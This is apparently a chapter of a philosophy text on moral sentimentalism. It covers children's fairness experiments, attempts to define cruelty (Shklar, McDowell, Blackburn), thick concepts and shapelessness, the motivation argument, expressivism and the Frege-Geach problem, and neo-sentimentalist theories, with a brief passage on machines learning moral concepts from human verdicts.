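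Children compare what they get with what others get. Peter Blake and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, tested pairs of children. An experimenter set out sweets for each child, and one of them decided whether both got their sweets or both got nothing. By middle childhood, children in all seven societies were giving up sweets to avoid getting less than the other child. Children in only three of the societies (Canada, the United States and Uganda) also gave up sweets to avoid getting more, and they started doing so later.

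In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the envy weight appears early and widely, while the guilt weight appears late and in fewer places. A child who refuses a split that gives her less than another child may simply be envious, especially since the other child didn't choose the split. A child who refuses a split that gives her more can't be acting from envy or resentment of her own treatment, though she may want to look fair to the experimenter.

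In some experiments, the child has no personal stake. In *Children Discard a Resource to Avoid Inequity*, Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson (2012) told six- to eight-year-olds about two boys who had cleaned their room, then asked the children to divide five erasers between the boys as a reward. After giving each boy two, most children preferred to throw the fifth away. In later work, Shaw and Olson found that children were more willing to give the extra eraser to one boy if a spinner gave both boys an equal chance of getting it. Like Diamond, these children seem to care about a fair chance as well as about who ends up with what.

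Children notice intentions as well. In *Outcomes versus Intentions* (2007), Matthias Sutter had schoolchildren and university students play games like those Falk and colleagues had used. Even the younger children took the proposer's alternatives into account, but they refused unequal offers much more often than the students did, whatever the alternatives were. A good motive did less to excuse a smaller share for them than it did for the students.

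## Cruelty and other concepts that describe and condemn at once

To use the formulas for unfairness, someone had to decide what a fair share was. Cruelty looks easier to define in neutral terms because it involves pain, and whether an act hurts somebody is a question of fact. Suppose we define a cruel act as one that causes pain on purpose.

| Case | Does it cause pain on purpose? | Is it cruel? |
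|---|---|---|
| A surgeon operates without anaesthetic because there is none | No, the pain is a side effect | No |
| A doctor presses on a sore abdomen to find out where it hurts | Yes | No |
| A court justly jails a thief so that he will suffer for what he did | Yes, if suffering counts as pain | No |
| A man can't be bothered to feed his dog | No | Yes |
| Care workers dress up a patient with dementia and laugh at him, and he never notices | No | Yes |

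The definition is right only about the surgeon. A torturer who only wants a name is cruel, even though he uses pain to get information just as the doctor does, so we can't exempt the doctor by saying that cruel people want pain for its own sake. The doctor's patient has agreed to the examination and stands to benefit from it, but schoolmasters who caned boys often sincerely believed that the boys would benefit, and many of the canings were cruel anyway.

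Other changes to the definition bring in moral words. We can exempt the court by saying that a punishment is cruel only if it is undeserved or excessive. We can include the dog's owner by counting pain that a person fails to prevent. But everyone fails to prevent a great deal of pain, and the owner is different because feeding the dog was his responsibility. Adding distress to the definition covers most humiliation, though not that of the patient who never notices. It would also count a woman as cruel for turning down a marriage proposal as kindly as she can.

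Motive alone doesn't seem to determine who is cruel. If cruel people were those who enjoy the suffering of others or don't mind it, they would include the dog's owner and the care workers. But they would also include a surgeon who stopped minding after thousands of operations but still does them well, and they wouldn't include a judge who, with regret, sends a man to be broken on the wheel because the law requires it.

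A neutral definition may still be possible, and a patient person could keep adding clauses. But the most useful clauses contain words like "excessive" and "responsibility", and we would have to define those neutrally too.

### Shklar on the worst vice

The political theorist Judith Shklar defines cruelty more narrowly in her essay *Putting Cruelty First* (1982), as deliberately hurting a weaker being physically to cause it anguish and fear. This definition handles the surgeon and the doctor, but it leaves out the dog and the patient with dementia. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), Shklar also discussed moral cruelty, persistent humiliation that leaves victims unable to trust themselves or anyone else. Invernizzi (2026), in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, reads her as concerned above all with what the powerful do to the weak in public life, and the narrow definition suits that purpose fairly well.

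Shklar's essay begins with a Catholic friend asking her, with some irritation, why liberals had to bring everything down to cruelty. He hated cruelty too, but they disagreed about whether anything was worse. In traditional Christian teaching, sins are offences against God, and pride is the worst because it rejects him. Cruelty is a wrong done entirely to another creature. Someone who ranks it first can't excuse it by appealing to anything higher, such as God's honour or the needs of the state.

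Unlike someone who puts cruelty first, as Shklar does, a utilitarian who thinks torture is terrible will still accept it if it prevents enough headaches. It is less clear what Shklar's ranking implies about torturing one person to stop someone else from torturing ten.

Shklar took her case mostly from Montaigne and Montesquieu. Montaigne looked into himself and found that the sight of cruelty revolted him at once. But he and Montesquieu also examined the excuses people gave for atrocities, and found them feeble. The Spaniards in the Americas professed what Montaigne considered the purest of religious doctrines and slaughtered people for gold. Montesquieu remarked that they had enslaved American Indians for trimming their beards in an unfamiliar way. Their examples suggest an argument that doesn't rest on revulsion. If nearly all the justifications for cruelty turn out to be bad, a person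 who refuses to consider them will probably make fewer terrible mistakes than one who weighs each on its merits.

Victims' experience matters partly because people who excuse cruelty are poor witnesses to it. Machiavelli asked whether a new prince would do better to rule cruelly or leniently. Montaigne read him as one of the prince's victims might, and asked whether it was better to beg for pity or show defiance. Uzbek, the tyrant in Montesquieu's *Persian Letters*, believes the women he torments in his harem all love him, until one of them kills herself to escape him. He is intelligent and free of superstition, so he doesn't lack reason. He could have learned what the harem was like by asking the women, if it had been safe for them to answer.

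However, Shklar warned against idealising victims. She thought Montaigne had overrated peasants and animals, and that Dickens had idolised children. The defeated are often "just losers", and bad luck doesn't make them good. Victims usually know better than anyone how much an act hurt and frightened them, but they can be wrong about whether it was cruel. A toddler who cries at a vaccination is right that it hurts, but that doesn't make the vaccination cruel.

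Shklar wanted to show what ranking cruelty first involves more than to prove that it is right, and she doubted that many people would accept all the consequences. One was misanthropy, since anyone who ranks it first will find much to hate in human beings. Gómez Ramos (2018), in *La insuficiencia política del 'rechazo de la crueldad'*, questions whether a single moral emotion can carry as much political weight as she later gave it.

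### Thick and thin concepts

Calling an act cruel both describes and condemns it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, the name "thick concept" for a concept that combines description and evaluation comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who discussed such concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Treachery, rudeness and courage are other examples. Wrongness and badness are thin concepts. You have a much better idea of what happened if a friend tells you that his brother did something cruel than if he tells you that his brother did something wrong, which could mean robbing a bank or forgetting a birthday.

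Williams thought that the facts guide people's use of thick concepts, and that these concepts give people reasons to act. This threatens the gap Hume pointed out between "is" and "ought". If the facts about the starving dog establish that its owner was cruel, and cruelty is by its nature a reason against doing something, we seem to have moved from "is" to "ought" without a separate moral premise.

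Philosophers who want to keep facts and values apart usually answer by splitting the concept in two. They say an act is cruel if and only if it is *C* and is bad because it is *C*. Here *C* stands for some neutral description, which the failed definitions of cruelty were all attempts to find. On R. M. Hare's version, *C* works as a rule for applying the word, and calling the act bad expresses the speaker's disapproval.

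### McDowell's argument

John McDowell argued that there needn't be any such description. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he held that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require, which includes knowing when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. However subtle she was, if she tried to write her outlook down as a code, applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong in some cases.

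He applied this to the meaning of moral words in a 1981 paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument in detail. Applied to cruelty, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose "cruel" means a neutral description plus disapproval. Then people who use the word competently are responding to some feature that we could specify in neutral terms.
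2. An outsider, such as a visiting anthropologist, could learn to recognise that feature. She could then predict what people would call cruel in new cases without trying to understand why they mind cruelty.
3. But the acts people call cruel may have no neutral feature in common. However many of them we list, there may be no neutral way of grouping just those acts together.
4. If so, she can't rely on a neutral formula that fits the old cases to give the right answers in new ones.
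5. So she has to grasp the concern that leads people to put the starved dog and the mocked patient in the same group, and "cruel" doesn't mean a neutral description plus disapproval.

Philosophers call a concept "shapeless" if the things it applies to have no neutral feature in common. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains why shapelessness is compatible with the truism that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some neutral way. The truism requires only that any cruel act differ neutrally from any act that isn't cruel, so cruel acts need not have a neutral feature in common.

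McDowell and Williams both allowed that an observer could anticipate how a community would use a word like "cruel" without sharing the community's values, though she would need to grasp the point of those values in imagination. Blomberg complains that it isn't clear how grasping a value in this way differs from accepting it. But a novelist who writes a convincing bigot does seem to grasp the bigot's values without accepting them.

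Most of the argument depends on step 3, and Roberts points out that McDowell offered no proof of it. McDowell mainly tried to remove the prejudice that anyone who uses a word consistently must be following a formula. He borrowed an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to "add 2" gets to 1,000 and continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Everything the pupil did earlier fitted "add 2", but it also fitted countless other rules. If even arithmetic depends on people finding the same continuation natural, it is hardly an objection to "cruel" that it does too. But all words depend on this, including "triangular", which has a neutral definition, so the example gives us no reason to think that "cruel" in particular lacks one.

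### Separating the description from the attitude

Hare rejected step 3. He imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but can see which qualities other people call kind, and who predicts that they will use the word for someone with very similar qualities. Such predictions are probably right in most cases. But Hare assumed that the cases where the word applies would look similar even to someone who had no idea why anyone cared about them, and McDowell doubted this.

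Simon Blackburn has a better reply. His example is the word "fat" said with a sneer, where the word describes a person and the tone expresses contempt. Someone who usually sneers at fat people might make an exception for the tenor Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him. An outsider who knew only who was fat couldn't predict who would get the sneer, yet the description and the contempt are plainly separate. So even if nobody can predict the use of "cruel" from a neutral description, describing and condemning may still be separable.

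Blackburn is also untroubled by shapelessness. He thinks the things we call "funny" or "gross" share no pattern that can be described in neutral terms, although, according to Blomberg, he thinks cruel things do. For consistency, he requires only that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. A man who condemns bullfighting but not foxhunting then has something to explain, even if nobody can define cruelty.

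Machiavelli's use of the word "cruelty" supports Blackburn. In *The Prince* he distinguished cruelties well used from cruelties badly used, and advised new rulers to commit theirs all at once. He evidently knew what the word meant. People also praise a comedian's impression of a politician as wonderfully cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* reports that many writers think thick concepts can be favourable in one context and unfavourable in another. McDowell's supporters could answer that these uses depend on the ordinary one, and that Machiavelli was shocking because he recommended acts that his readers condemned by calling them cruel.

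Roberts discusses another kind of analysis, by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka. On this approach, an act is cruel if it is bad because of certain features related to making others suffer, but the definition doesn't list those features. The neutral part of the definition gives only the general topic, so we have to evaluate each act to decide whether it is cruel. This explains why the surgeon isn't cruel, since the pain he causes doesn't make the operation wrong. It also allows for McDowell's point that the anthropologist will probably need to think about what is bad to use the word.

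But even if nobody can apply "cruel" without making evaluations, a rationalist can say that people make them by reasoning. McDowell's argument is about values rather than emotions, so a sentimentalist needs a further argument to show that these values depend on feeling.

### Learning a word from finitely many cases

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think there must be a pattern. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they start from how closely moral verdicts follow ordinary facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, then learn that this saved a life and change our minds, then learn that it led to many more deaths and change them back. They also argue from learning. A child hears people call a limited number of acts cruel, then applies the word to new acts, and other people mostly agree. The best explanation, they think, is that she has picked up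 something the acts have in common, even if it is very complicated and takes the form "*A* or *B* or *C*".

Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the victim consented, are enough to describe any act. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible kinds of act. If a child learning the word "cruel" knows whether 1,000 of them are cruel, 1,047,576 remain. Each of these could be cruel or not, so there are 2^1,047,576 ways to sort them, all consistent with what she has learned. She can judge new cases well only if she favours some ways of sorting over others, and favours the same ones as the people around her.

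Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, collects several replies. One is that a child would struggle to learn a very complicated pattern, while a simple one should be easy to state, and nobody has stated it. Another comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. This suggests that they compare things with typical examples rather than look for a feature all birds share. McDowell's own answer is that people apply a concept to new cases in the same way because they share a form of life, which includes their interests, sense of humour and ideas of what is outrageous.

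The reply from typical examples is compatible with a neutral rule. Suppose we call an act cruel if it meets at least two of three conditions: the victim suffers badly, the victim is helpless, and the person responsible is amused. The starved dog suffers and is helpless. The mocked patient is helpless and amuses the care workers. A soldier whose comrades beat him up for fun suffers and amuses them, though he isn't helpless. No single condition holds in all three cases, but "at least two of three" is still a neutral rule. It is a bad rule, because it makes painful surgery on a baby cruel. Comparing acts with a typical example is a more elaborate version of this kind of rule, so Rosch's findings count against a feature shared by all cruel acts but not against a pattern of features.

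McDowell's answer is stronger because it explains why people favour the same ways of sorting. On this view, cruel acts may belong together because of how people respond to them. Jackson and his colleagues could reply that human responses are also facts, which a scientist could in principle describe neutrally. McDowell might accept that, since, as Tsu notes, he claimed only that the acts themselves need not share a pattern, whereas Jackson and his colleagues claim that they must.

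A machine may be able to learn a pattern that no one can write down, and then calculate with it. Seo and Thorson's *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs* gives the example of recognising the letter "A". English readers do it at a glance but couldn't state rules for doing it. Computers learned to read handwriting from labelled examples before any programmer had satisfactorily defined an "A", and they didn't need to care about letters to do it. A machine might learn to apply "cruel" in the same way, and systems trained on human verdicts attempt something similar. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has used artificial neural networks to defend shapelessness, as evidence that a natural creature could master a shapeless concept. But if a network succeeds using only neutral inputs, there is a neutral pattern in the broad sense that Jackson and his colleagues have in mind, because the network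 calculates its answer from those inputs.

McDowell's argument is therefore a problem for anyone who hopes to define cruelty in a sentence or a page, but much less of a problem for someone who hopes to calculate it. A machine trained on people's verdicts about cruelty would still reproduce their mistakes, like a formula fitted to a caste society's views on fair shares. Montaigne held that any punishment beyond simple death was cruel, and the church authorities objected. The verdicts of a machine trained on theirs would have contradicted his.

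### Knowing that an act is cruel and seeing a reason to stop

A prison guard might be very good at recognising cruelty. He can tell which jokes will humiliate a prisoner and which will only annoy him. He calls the humiliating ones cruel, and he chooses to tell those. He uses the word "cruel" as well as anyone, but he doesn't see a joke's cruelty as a reason not to tell it.

McDowell has to deny that this guard sees exactly what a kind person would see. He identified kindness with a sensitivity, so if two people could see the same thing and only one acted kindly, kindness would have to include something else. He followed Aristotle in suggesting that when people fail to act well, a competing desire has clouded their view. For a kind guard, the prisoner's humiliation silences the fun of the joke, which means that the fun is no reason at all to tell it, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

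This is a good description of kindness, and most people would think less of a guard who held back only after weighing up the laughs. Clouded vision is a plausible account of a decent guard who gives in to temptation. It doesn't fit the cruel guard nearly as well, because he has to see the humiliation clearly to enjoy it. McDowell could insist that the cruel guard doesn't *fully* see it, since seeing it fully includes minding it. But then the two guards differ in what they mind, and it isn't obvious what we gain by calling that a difference in what they see. McDowell discussed a similar objection, that perception can't move anyone to act without a contribution from the will, and later developed a theory on which values merit certain responses.

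The argument about patterns shows at most that using "cruel" correctly requires understanding what other people care about, not that it requires emotion. The guard has that understanding, though how far psychopaths grasp harm in the same way is a separate question. Emotion is more likely to be necessary for seeing cruelty as a reason to stop, because that requires some concern about what happens to the victim, which most people feel as pity or horror.

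Even here, McDowell's argument establishes a need for concern, not for any particular feeling. A Kantian guard might refuse to humiliate prisoners because she is committed to never treating a person as a plaything, while feeling very little about the prisoners themselves. Montaigne seems to have been different. He wrote that his horror of cruelty did more to make him merciful than any example of mercy could.

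## Whether a moral judgement consists of an emotion

The best-known argument that moral judgements consist at least partly of emotions, or of something like them, is based on how these judgements motivate people. If the guard who enjoys humiliating prisoners said that his jokes were wrong as well as cruel, but kept telling them without any reluctance, many philosophers would doubt that he meant it. They say that if he really thought the jokes were wrong, he would be at least a little inclined to stop, and that a belief alone couldn't incline him to do anything.

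### The argument from motivation

In Hume's version of the argument, people's moral views affect what they do, and reason alone can't have this effect, so moral views can't come from reason alone. Hume defends the claim about reason in *Of the influencing motives of the will* by going through the two kinds of reasoning he recognised. A merchant can add up his accounts, but the total affects what he does only because he wants to pay his debts. He can also reason about causes and effects and learn that an old ship will probably sink, but that won't change his plans unless he cares about the cargo or the crew.

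Hume added that passions don't represent anything. When he was angry, he wrote, his anger no more referred to an object than his thirst or his height did. He concluded that reason can't contradict a passion, except by correcting a false belief that the passion depends on. He therefore thought that preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger wasn't contrary to reason. The comparison with thirst is odd, since people are normally angry at someone for something, and most sentimentalists now think that emotions do represent things.

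There is also a gap in the argument. As Kauppinen points out, reasoning is a process and a judgement is a state. Even if reasoning never moves anyone to act, it might produce a belief that does, and Hume himself allowed that beliefs about future pleasure can motivate. Philosophers now usually close the gap by talking about beliefs instead:

1. Moral judgements by their nature motivate the people who make them.
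2. Beliefs alone don't motivate anyone.
3. So moral judgements aren't merely beliefs. They consist at least partly of some other state that does motivate.

The second premise relies on a difference between beliefs and desires. We change our beliefs to fit the world, whereas our desires lead us to change the world. If your car won't start, for example, you stop believing that it works, but you still want it to, so you phone a mechanic.

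Even if both premises are true, they don't show that a moral judgement consists of an emotion. A desire, plan or commitment would also satisfy the conclusion, so the argument supports sentimentalism only in a broad sense.

The guard is a problem for the first premise. Philosophers use the word "amoralist" for someone who makes moral judgements but doesn't care about them. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" the guard means only "what other people call wrong". That may be true of some amoralists, but if the guard argues about difficult cases and tells his colleagues that the usual opinion about one of them is mistaken, he can't mean only that. Anyone who still insists that he isn't making moral judgements seems to be making the premise true by definition.

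Depression is a more ordinary problem for the view that a moral judgement consists of an emotion. Suppose a woman has visited her lonely father every Sunday for years because she thinks she should. She becomes severely depressed and stays in bed. She still says she ought to go, and she isn't just repeating what other people think, but she feels no pull to do it. It would be strange to say that she has changed her mind about ethics.

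Defenders of the argument usually respond by weakening the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that moral judgements motivate "defeasibly", meaning that conditions like depression can interfere. The weaker premise is much more plausible, but it supports less. If the daughter still makes the judgement when she has no motivation left, motivation can't be part of that judgement. A rationalist can say that she has a belief about what is right, and that healthy people also have a desire to do what is right, which she has lost because of depression.

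Michael Smith objected to this explanation in 1994. In his example, a good person plans to vote for one party until a friend convinces her that it would be wrong, and her motivation changes along with her verdict. He argued that if it changed only because she had a general desire to do whatever is right, she would care about morality itself and not directly about the people her vote affects. He called this a fetish. But a decent person can surely care about both, and a general desire to do right seems useful when someone has just discovered that she was wrong about something.

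John McDowell rejected the second premise, arguing that the way a kind person sees a situation can explain what she does without a separate desire. We can say that she wanted to help, but only because seeing the need had already moved her. He would presumably say that the depressed daughter no longer sees her father's loneliness as she used to. That may be true, since depression changes what people notice. But she still judges that she ought to visit him, and that judgement doesn't motivate her. McDowell's view also offers little support to someone who wants to keep feeling out of ethics. David McNaughton suggested that seeing a situation in a particular way can already be a way of caring about it.

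So the argument doesn't show that every moral judgement contains a motive, but a weaker claim still holds. If a whole community had a word "wrong" that never affected what anyone did, felt or said to anyone else, we would have little reason to translate it as our moral word "wrong".

### From exclamations to plans

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer thought that if you tell someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money", the only fact you state is that they stole it. Calling the theft wrong is like saying "You stole that money" in what he called "a peculiar tone of horror" (reprinted in Peped's *Extract 1*, 2011). Schroeder's *Frege–Geach problem* (2012) explains that on this theory, known as emotivism, "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common".

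Ayer thought that moral statements express disapproval rather than report it. Suppose Ann says that eating people is wrong, and Beth says that it isn't. If Ann were only reporting her disapproval, Beth could agree that Ann disapproves and still deny that eating people is wrong. On Ayer's view, Ann expresses her disapproval much as someone who shouts "Ouch!" expresses pain without describing it. The two women disagree because they have opposed attitudes that can't both be satisfied.

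Emotivists had trouble saying which feeling moral judgements express. Someone who thinks torture is wrong may feel horror, but someone who thinks a tax allowance is slightly unfair doesn't seem to feel a faint version of the same horror. Later philosophers in this tradition, known as expressivists, therefore tried to identify moral attitudes by their role in a person's mental life instead of by how they feel.

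Simon Blackburn holds that moral judgements involve attitudes towards other attitudes. If I disapprove of pollution, I want to avoid polluting, but I also think better of people who share my aversion and worse of people who don't, and I would rather not lose the aversion myself. This separates disapproval from mere dislike, since people who dislike coriander don't usually hope to go on disliking it.

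On Allan Gibbard's account, to think that stealing is wrong is to think that it makes sense for a thief to feel guilty and for other people to resent him, unless he has an excuse such as ignorance. To think that a feeling makes sense, Gibbard held, is to accept norms that permit it. In later work, he described such thoughts as plans for what to do and feel in situations that might arise. A person can accept a norm for guilt without feeling guilty.

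### The little brother

Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept the second line, so the words "lying is wrong" don't express disapproval of lying there. But if their meaning in the first line is to express disapproval, they seem to mean different things in the two lines. The argument would then rest on a pun, like concluding that Barclays is beside a river because it is a bank, an example from Woods's *The Frege-Geach Problem*. Yet the argument about lying is plainly valid. Geach used a similar argument in 1965, in which the brother torments a cat. The problem is also named after Gottlob Frege because Geach credited him with distinguishing the content of a claim from the act of asserting it.

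For sentimentalists, this is more than a technicality about grammar, because people constantly use logic in ethics, as we saw with bullfighting. We normally say that an argument is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. If moral judgements are passions, and passions are no more true or false than thirst is, it's hard to see how one could follow from another or contradict it. Schroeder (2008) notes in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* that, besides logical arguments, expressivists have to explain thoughts such as hoping that something is good or wondering whether it is.

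Hare made the first helpful reply. Someone who says "This is not green" isn't calling anything green, but "green" still has its usual meaning, because it contributes to the whole sentence in the usual way. Expressivists could likewise give a rule for working out the attitude that a complex moral sentence expresses from the attitudes that simple ones express. The rule also has to explain why the right arguments are valid. Schroeder points out that a rule can be perfectly definite without telling us what "not" means, such as a rule on which adding "not" to any moral sentence turns it into a promise to marry before July.

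Blackburn proposed in the 1980s that the conditional about lying expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying while not disapproving of getting your brother to lie. Anyone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has the combination they disapprove of.

Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that Blackburn's proposal makes too many arguments valid. Suppose a tyrant will torture hostages if anyone disapproves of lying without disapproving of whistling. It might then be wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of whistling. On Blackburn's proposal, that thought is the same attitude as "if lying is wrong, whistling is wrong". So if we added "lying is wrong", we could validly conclude that whistling is wrong, which is absurd. A person who disapproves of her own attitudes has a problem, but she hasn't contradicted herself.

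Gibbard's account, which uses plans, works better. Plans about whether to blame people for lying and whether to blame them for getting a little brother to lie can be combined in four ways.

| Blame for lying? | Blame for getting your brother to lie? | Which premise rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" |
| No | Yes | "Lying is wrong" |
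| No | No | "Lying is wrong" |

Only the top row is left, and it includes blame for getting your brother to lie, so the conclusion follows. This works like an ordinary truth table. We can also add facts to the rows to handle mixed claims such as "lying is wrong but fun". If Gibbard is right, moral reasoning can be as rigorous as any other, even though moral judgements aren't ordinary beliefs.

The table shows which states of mind must conflict if the argument is valid, but not why they conflict. Critics have pressed this objection using sentences that contain the word "not".

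| What Jon thinks | Jon's attitude |
|---|---|
| He doesn't think that lying is wrong | He doesn't disapprove of lying |
| He thinks that lying is not wrong | ? |
| He thinks that not lying is wrong | He disapproves of not lying |

Disapproval alone gives us nothing to put in the middle row. Blackburn says that Jon *tolerates* lying, but then we need to know why tolerating lying is inconsistent with disapproving of it. Two beliefs are inconsistent when they can't both be true, whereas tolerance and disapproval are different attitudes to the same thing. Schroeder complains that expressivists assume this inconsistency, and that they would need a new attitude for every way of building sentences, which would mean thousands of attitudes.

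In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder worked out the best alternative he could find. On this theory, to think lying is wrong is to *be for blaming* people for lying. This gives the missing "not" a place, because Jon can be for *not* blaming them. But "or" and "if" also join moral claims to ordinary ones, as in "lying is wrong or grass is green". To handle these, Schroeder had to treat the belief that grass is green as being for proceeding as if grass is green. He thought even this theory couldn't account for tenses and words like "possibly". Woods, however, thinks the objections to Blackburn and Gibbard aren't conclusive. Approving and disapproving of the same act do seem to conflict, whether or not anyone can explain why in more basic terms.

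Hybrid theories avoid most of this by adding a belief to the emotion. On one version, Ann's judgement that lying is wrong consists of disapproval of whatever breaks trust and a belief that lying breaks trust. When she accepts the conditional, she has the same disapproval and believes that if lying breaks trust, so does getting your brother to lie. The argument is valid because the belief in its conclusion follows logically from the beliefs in its premises.

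A drawback of this hybrid view is that the disapproval plays no part in the reasoning. People also disapprove of different things. If Beth disapproves of whatever reduces happiness and Ann disapproves of something else, then when Ann says that lying is wrong and Beth denies it, both of their beliefs could be true. Hybrid theorists then have to say, as Ayer's followers did, that the women disagree in attitude.

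### When the judgement is the anger

Jesse Prinz holds a more literal version of the constitutive claim. According to his *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), a person who thinks stealing is wrong has a sentiment that disposes her to feel angry when others steal and guilty when she does. When she hears of a theft, the sentiment produces anger, and that anger *is* her judgement that the theft was wrong.

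Prinz can say this because, unlike Hume, he thinks emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. He also thinks they represent whatever they have the function of detecting, in roughly the sense that a smoke alarm's noise represents smoke. Anger at a theft represents it as the sort of thing that arouses the judge's disapproval, which is what Prinz takes wrongness to be. The judgement can therefore be true or false. It also motivates, since anger moves people to punish, while disgust may only make them keep away.

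One problem is relativism. If wrongness depends on the judge's sentiments, a practice that Ann condemns and Beth approves of is wrong relative to Ann and right relative to Beth. The little brother example is also still a problem, because someone can wonder what would follow if lying were wrong without being angry with anyone. But the most obvious difficulty is that people seem to make moral judgements without any emotion. A magistrate who convicts her thirtieth shoplifter of the month may feel only tired and still think shoplifting is wrong.

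### When an emotion fits

Philosophers who think that values *merit* emotions can explain the magistrate's judgement. McDowell and David Wiggins compared values with colours. Perhaps we can't say what redness is without mentioning how red things look to us. Similarly, we can't say what it is for a joke to be funny without mentioning amusement. But plenty of unfunny things amuse people, so a funny joke has to be one that merits amusement. On this approach, the magistrate believes that shoplifting merits anger or guilt, and she can believe this while feeling neither. Her belief can also appear in a conditional like any other, so the approach faces no special problem about logic.

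Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call this general approach neo-sentimentalism. They include Gibbard because he also thinks moral judgements are about when an emotion is appropriate, though he explains "appropriate" in terms of norms rather than beliefs.

But an emotion can be appropriate or inappropriate for reasons that have nothing to do with its object. Suppose your uncle whispers a very good joke about the dead man at his funeral. It would be wrong to laugh, and perhaps wrong even to be amused, but the joke is still funny. Or suppose your boss tells a feeble joke and will promote anyone who is amused by it. That gives you an excellent reason to be amused, but it doesn't make the joke any better. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, and it arises for moral judgements too. If a man cheats an employee of her wages and will sack her if he senses any resentment, she may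 have strong reasons not to resent him, but he has still wronged her.

D'Arms and Jacobson's solution is to ask whether an emotion presents its object accurately. Envy, for example, presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy is fitting, even if it is mean of you to feel it. Similarly, being at a funeral can be a reason not to be amused by a joke, but it doesn't make the joke any less funny.

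This works well for envy because we can describe what envy presents without using the word "enviable". It's harder with resentment. If resentment presents an act as wrong, then saying that an act is wrong if resentment presents it accurately only means that it's wrong if it's wrong. We could say instead that resentment presents an act as showing ill will or indifference. But the clerk's honest mistake that cost people their pensions seemed unfair before anyone had acted with ill will or indifference.

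McDowell and Wiggins accept the circle. They think we can identify amusement only as the response that funny things merit, and funniness only as what merits amusement, but that explaining each through the other is still informative. That is believable for jokes, since it's hard to see how a joke could be funny if nobody could ever be amused by it. It is less convincing for torture. A rationalist will say that torture merits indignation *because* it is wrong, and that it would be wrong even if nobody could feel indignation. Adam Smith's solution was to call a feeling fitting if an informed and impartial spectator would share it, so which feelings are fitting depends heavily on how we describe the spectator.

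### Appearances and beliefs

Antti Kauppinen distinguishes moral appearances from moral beliefs, which the other theories conflate. A stick half in water looks bent even to someone who believes it is straight. Kauppinen thinks emotions supply similar appearances in morality, so an action can seem wrong even to someone who believes it is right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to reveal where Jim, who has escaped from slavery, is hiding, but it *seems* to him that doing so would be wrong. His feeling and his belief conflict, so they can't be the same thing.

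Kauppinen holds that these appearances come from sentiments we expect other people to share. They arise without our choosing them, make an act seem right or wrong, and incline us to believe that it is. He takes the moral judgement itself to be a belief, roughly about what the standards of an ideal judge would permit or require. We often form such beliefs because of how things appear, but we can also reach them by argument or keep them after the feeling has gone.

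This explains why both sides of the dispute about motivation seemed partly right. Moral appearances motivate because they are emotional, but a person can hold a moral belief without being motivated by it, as the guard and the depressed daughter do. Richard Joyce has remarked that someone might care no more about what an ideal judge would want than about whether drunken Vikings would mock him. Kauppinen can admit this is possible, though he thinks fully competent moral agents are sensitive to their moral beliefs.

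It's less clear that all moral appearances are emotional. Kauppinen argues that they must be, because they feel different from mathematical intuitions and move us to act. This is true of Huck's moral appearances. But Clarke's principle of equity seems right in much the same unemotional way as a simple sum does. A rationalist could accept Kauppinen's distinction and say that only some moral appearances are feelings.

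### Calm judgements

Hume had an explanation for judgements that don't seem emotional. He thought some passions, including benevolence and even resentment, can be so calm that we notice them only by their effects. In his view, people mistake these passions for reason because reasoning is calm too.

This idea is easy to develop in terms of dispositions. A glass sitting safely in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Likewise, the magistrate may disapprove of shoplifting while feeling only tired, because she would be indignant if someone robbed her sister's shop and ashamed if she stole something herself. If she wouldn't mind either, we might wonder whether she thinks stealing is wrong or is just applying the law. Prinz could use his notion of a sentiment to say this, provided he allowed that a moral judgement can be either the sentiment or the emotion it produces.

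This answers the objection about calmness, but it makes the constitutive claim harder to support. The rationalist can agree that the magistrate has these dispositions and say that she has them *because* she judges stealing to be wrong. A person who believes there is a snake in the bath is disposed to scream, but few would say the belief consists in that disposition.

Some people also seem to judge first and acquire the disposition later. Suppose a good argument convinces a man that eating meat is wrong, so he orders lentils instead. He feels no guilt about the meat he has eaten and no anger at his friends, and hearing a slaughterhouse described wouldn't make him feel either. A year later he may feel both. It would be odd to say that he didn't think eating meat was wrong until then, since that was why he ordered the lentils. Gibbard can describe him quite well, as someone who accepts that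 guilt would make sense before he can feel it.

### How much emotion each theory requires

The theories run from those that require an actual feeling when someone makes a moral judgement to those that require none.

| Theory | What the judge needs at that moment |
|---|---|
| Prinz | An emotion such as anger or guilt, which is the judgement |
| Ayer | A feeling of disapproval for the words to express |
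| Blackburn, and hybrid theories that include disapproval | A settled attitude, which the judge need not feel |
| Gibbard | Acceptance of norms or plans for guilt and resentment |
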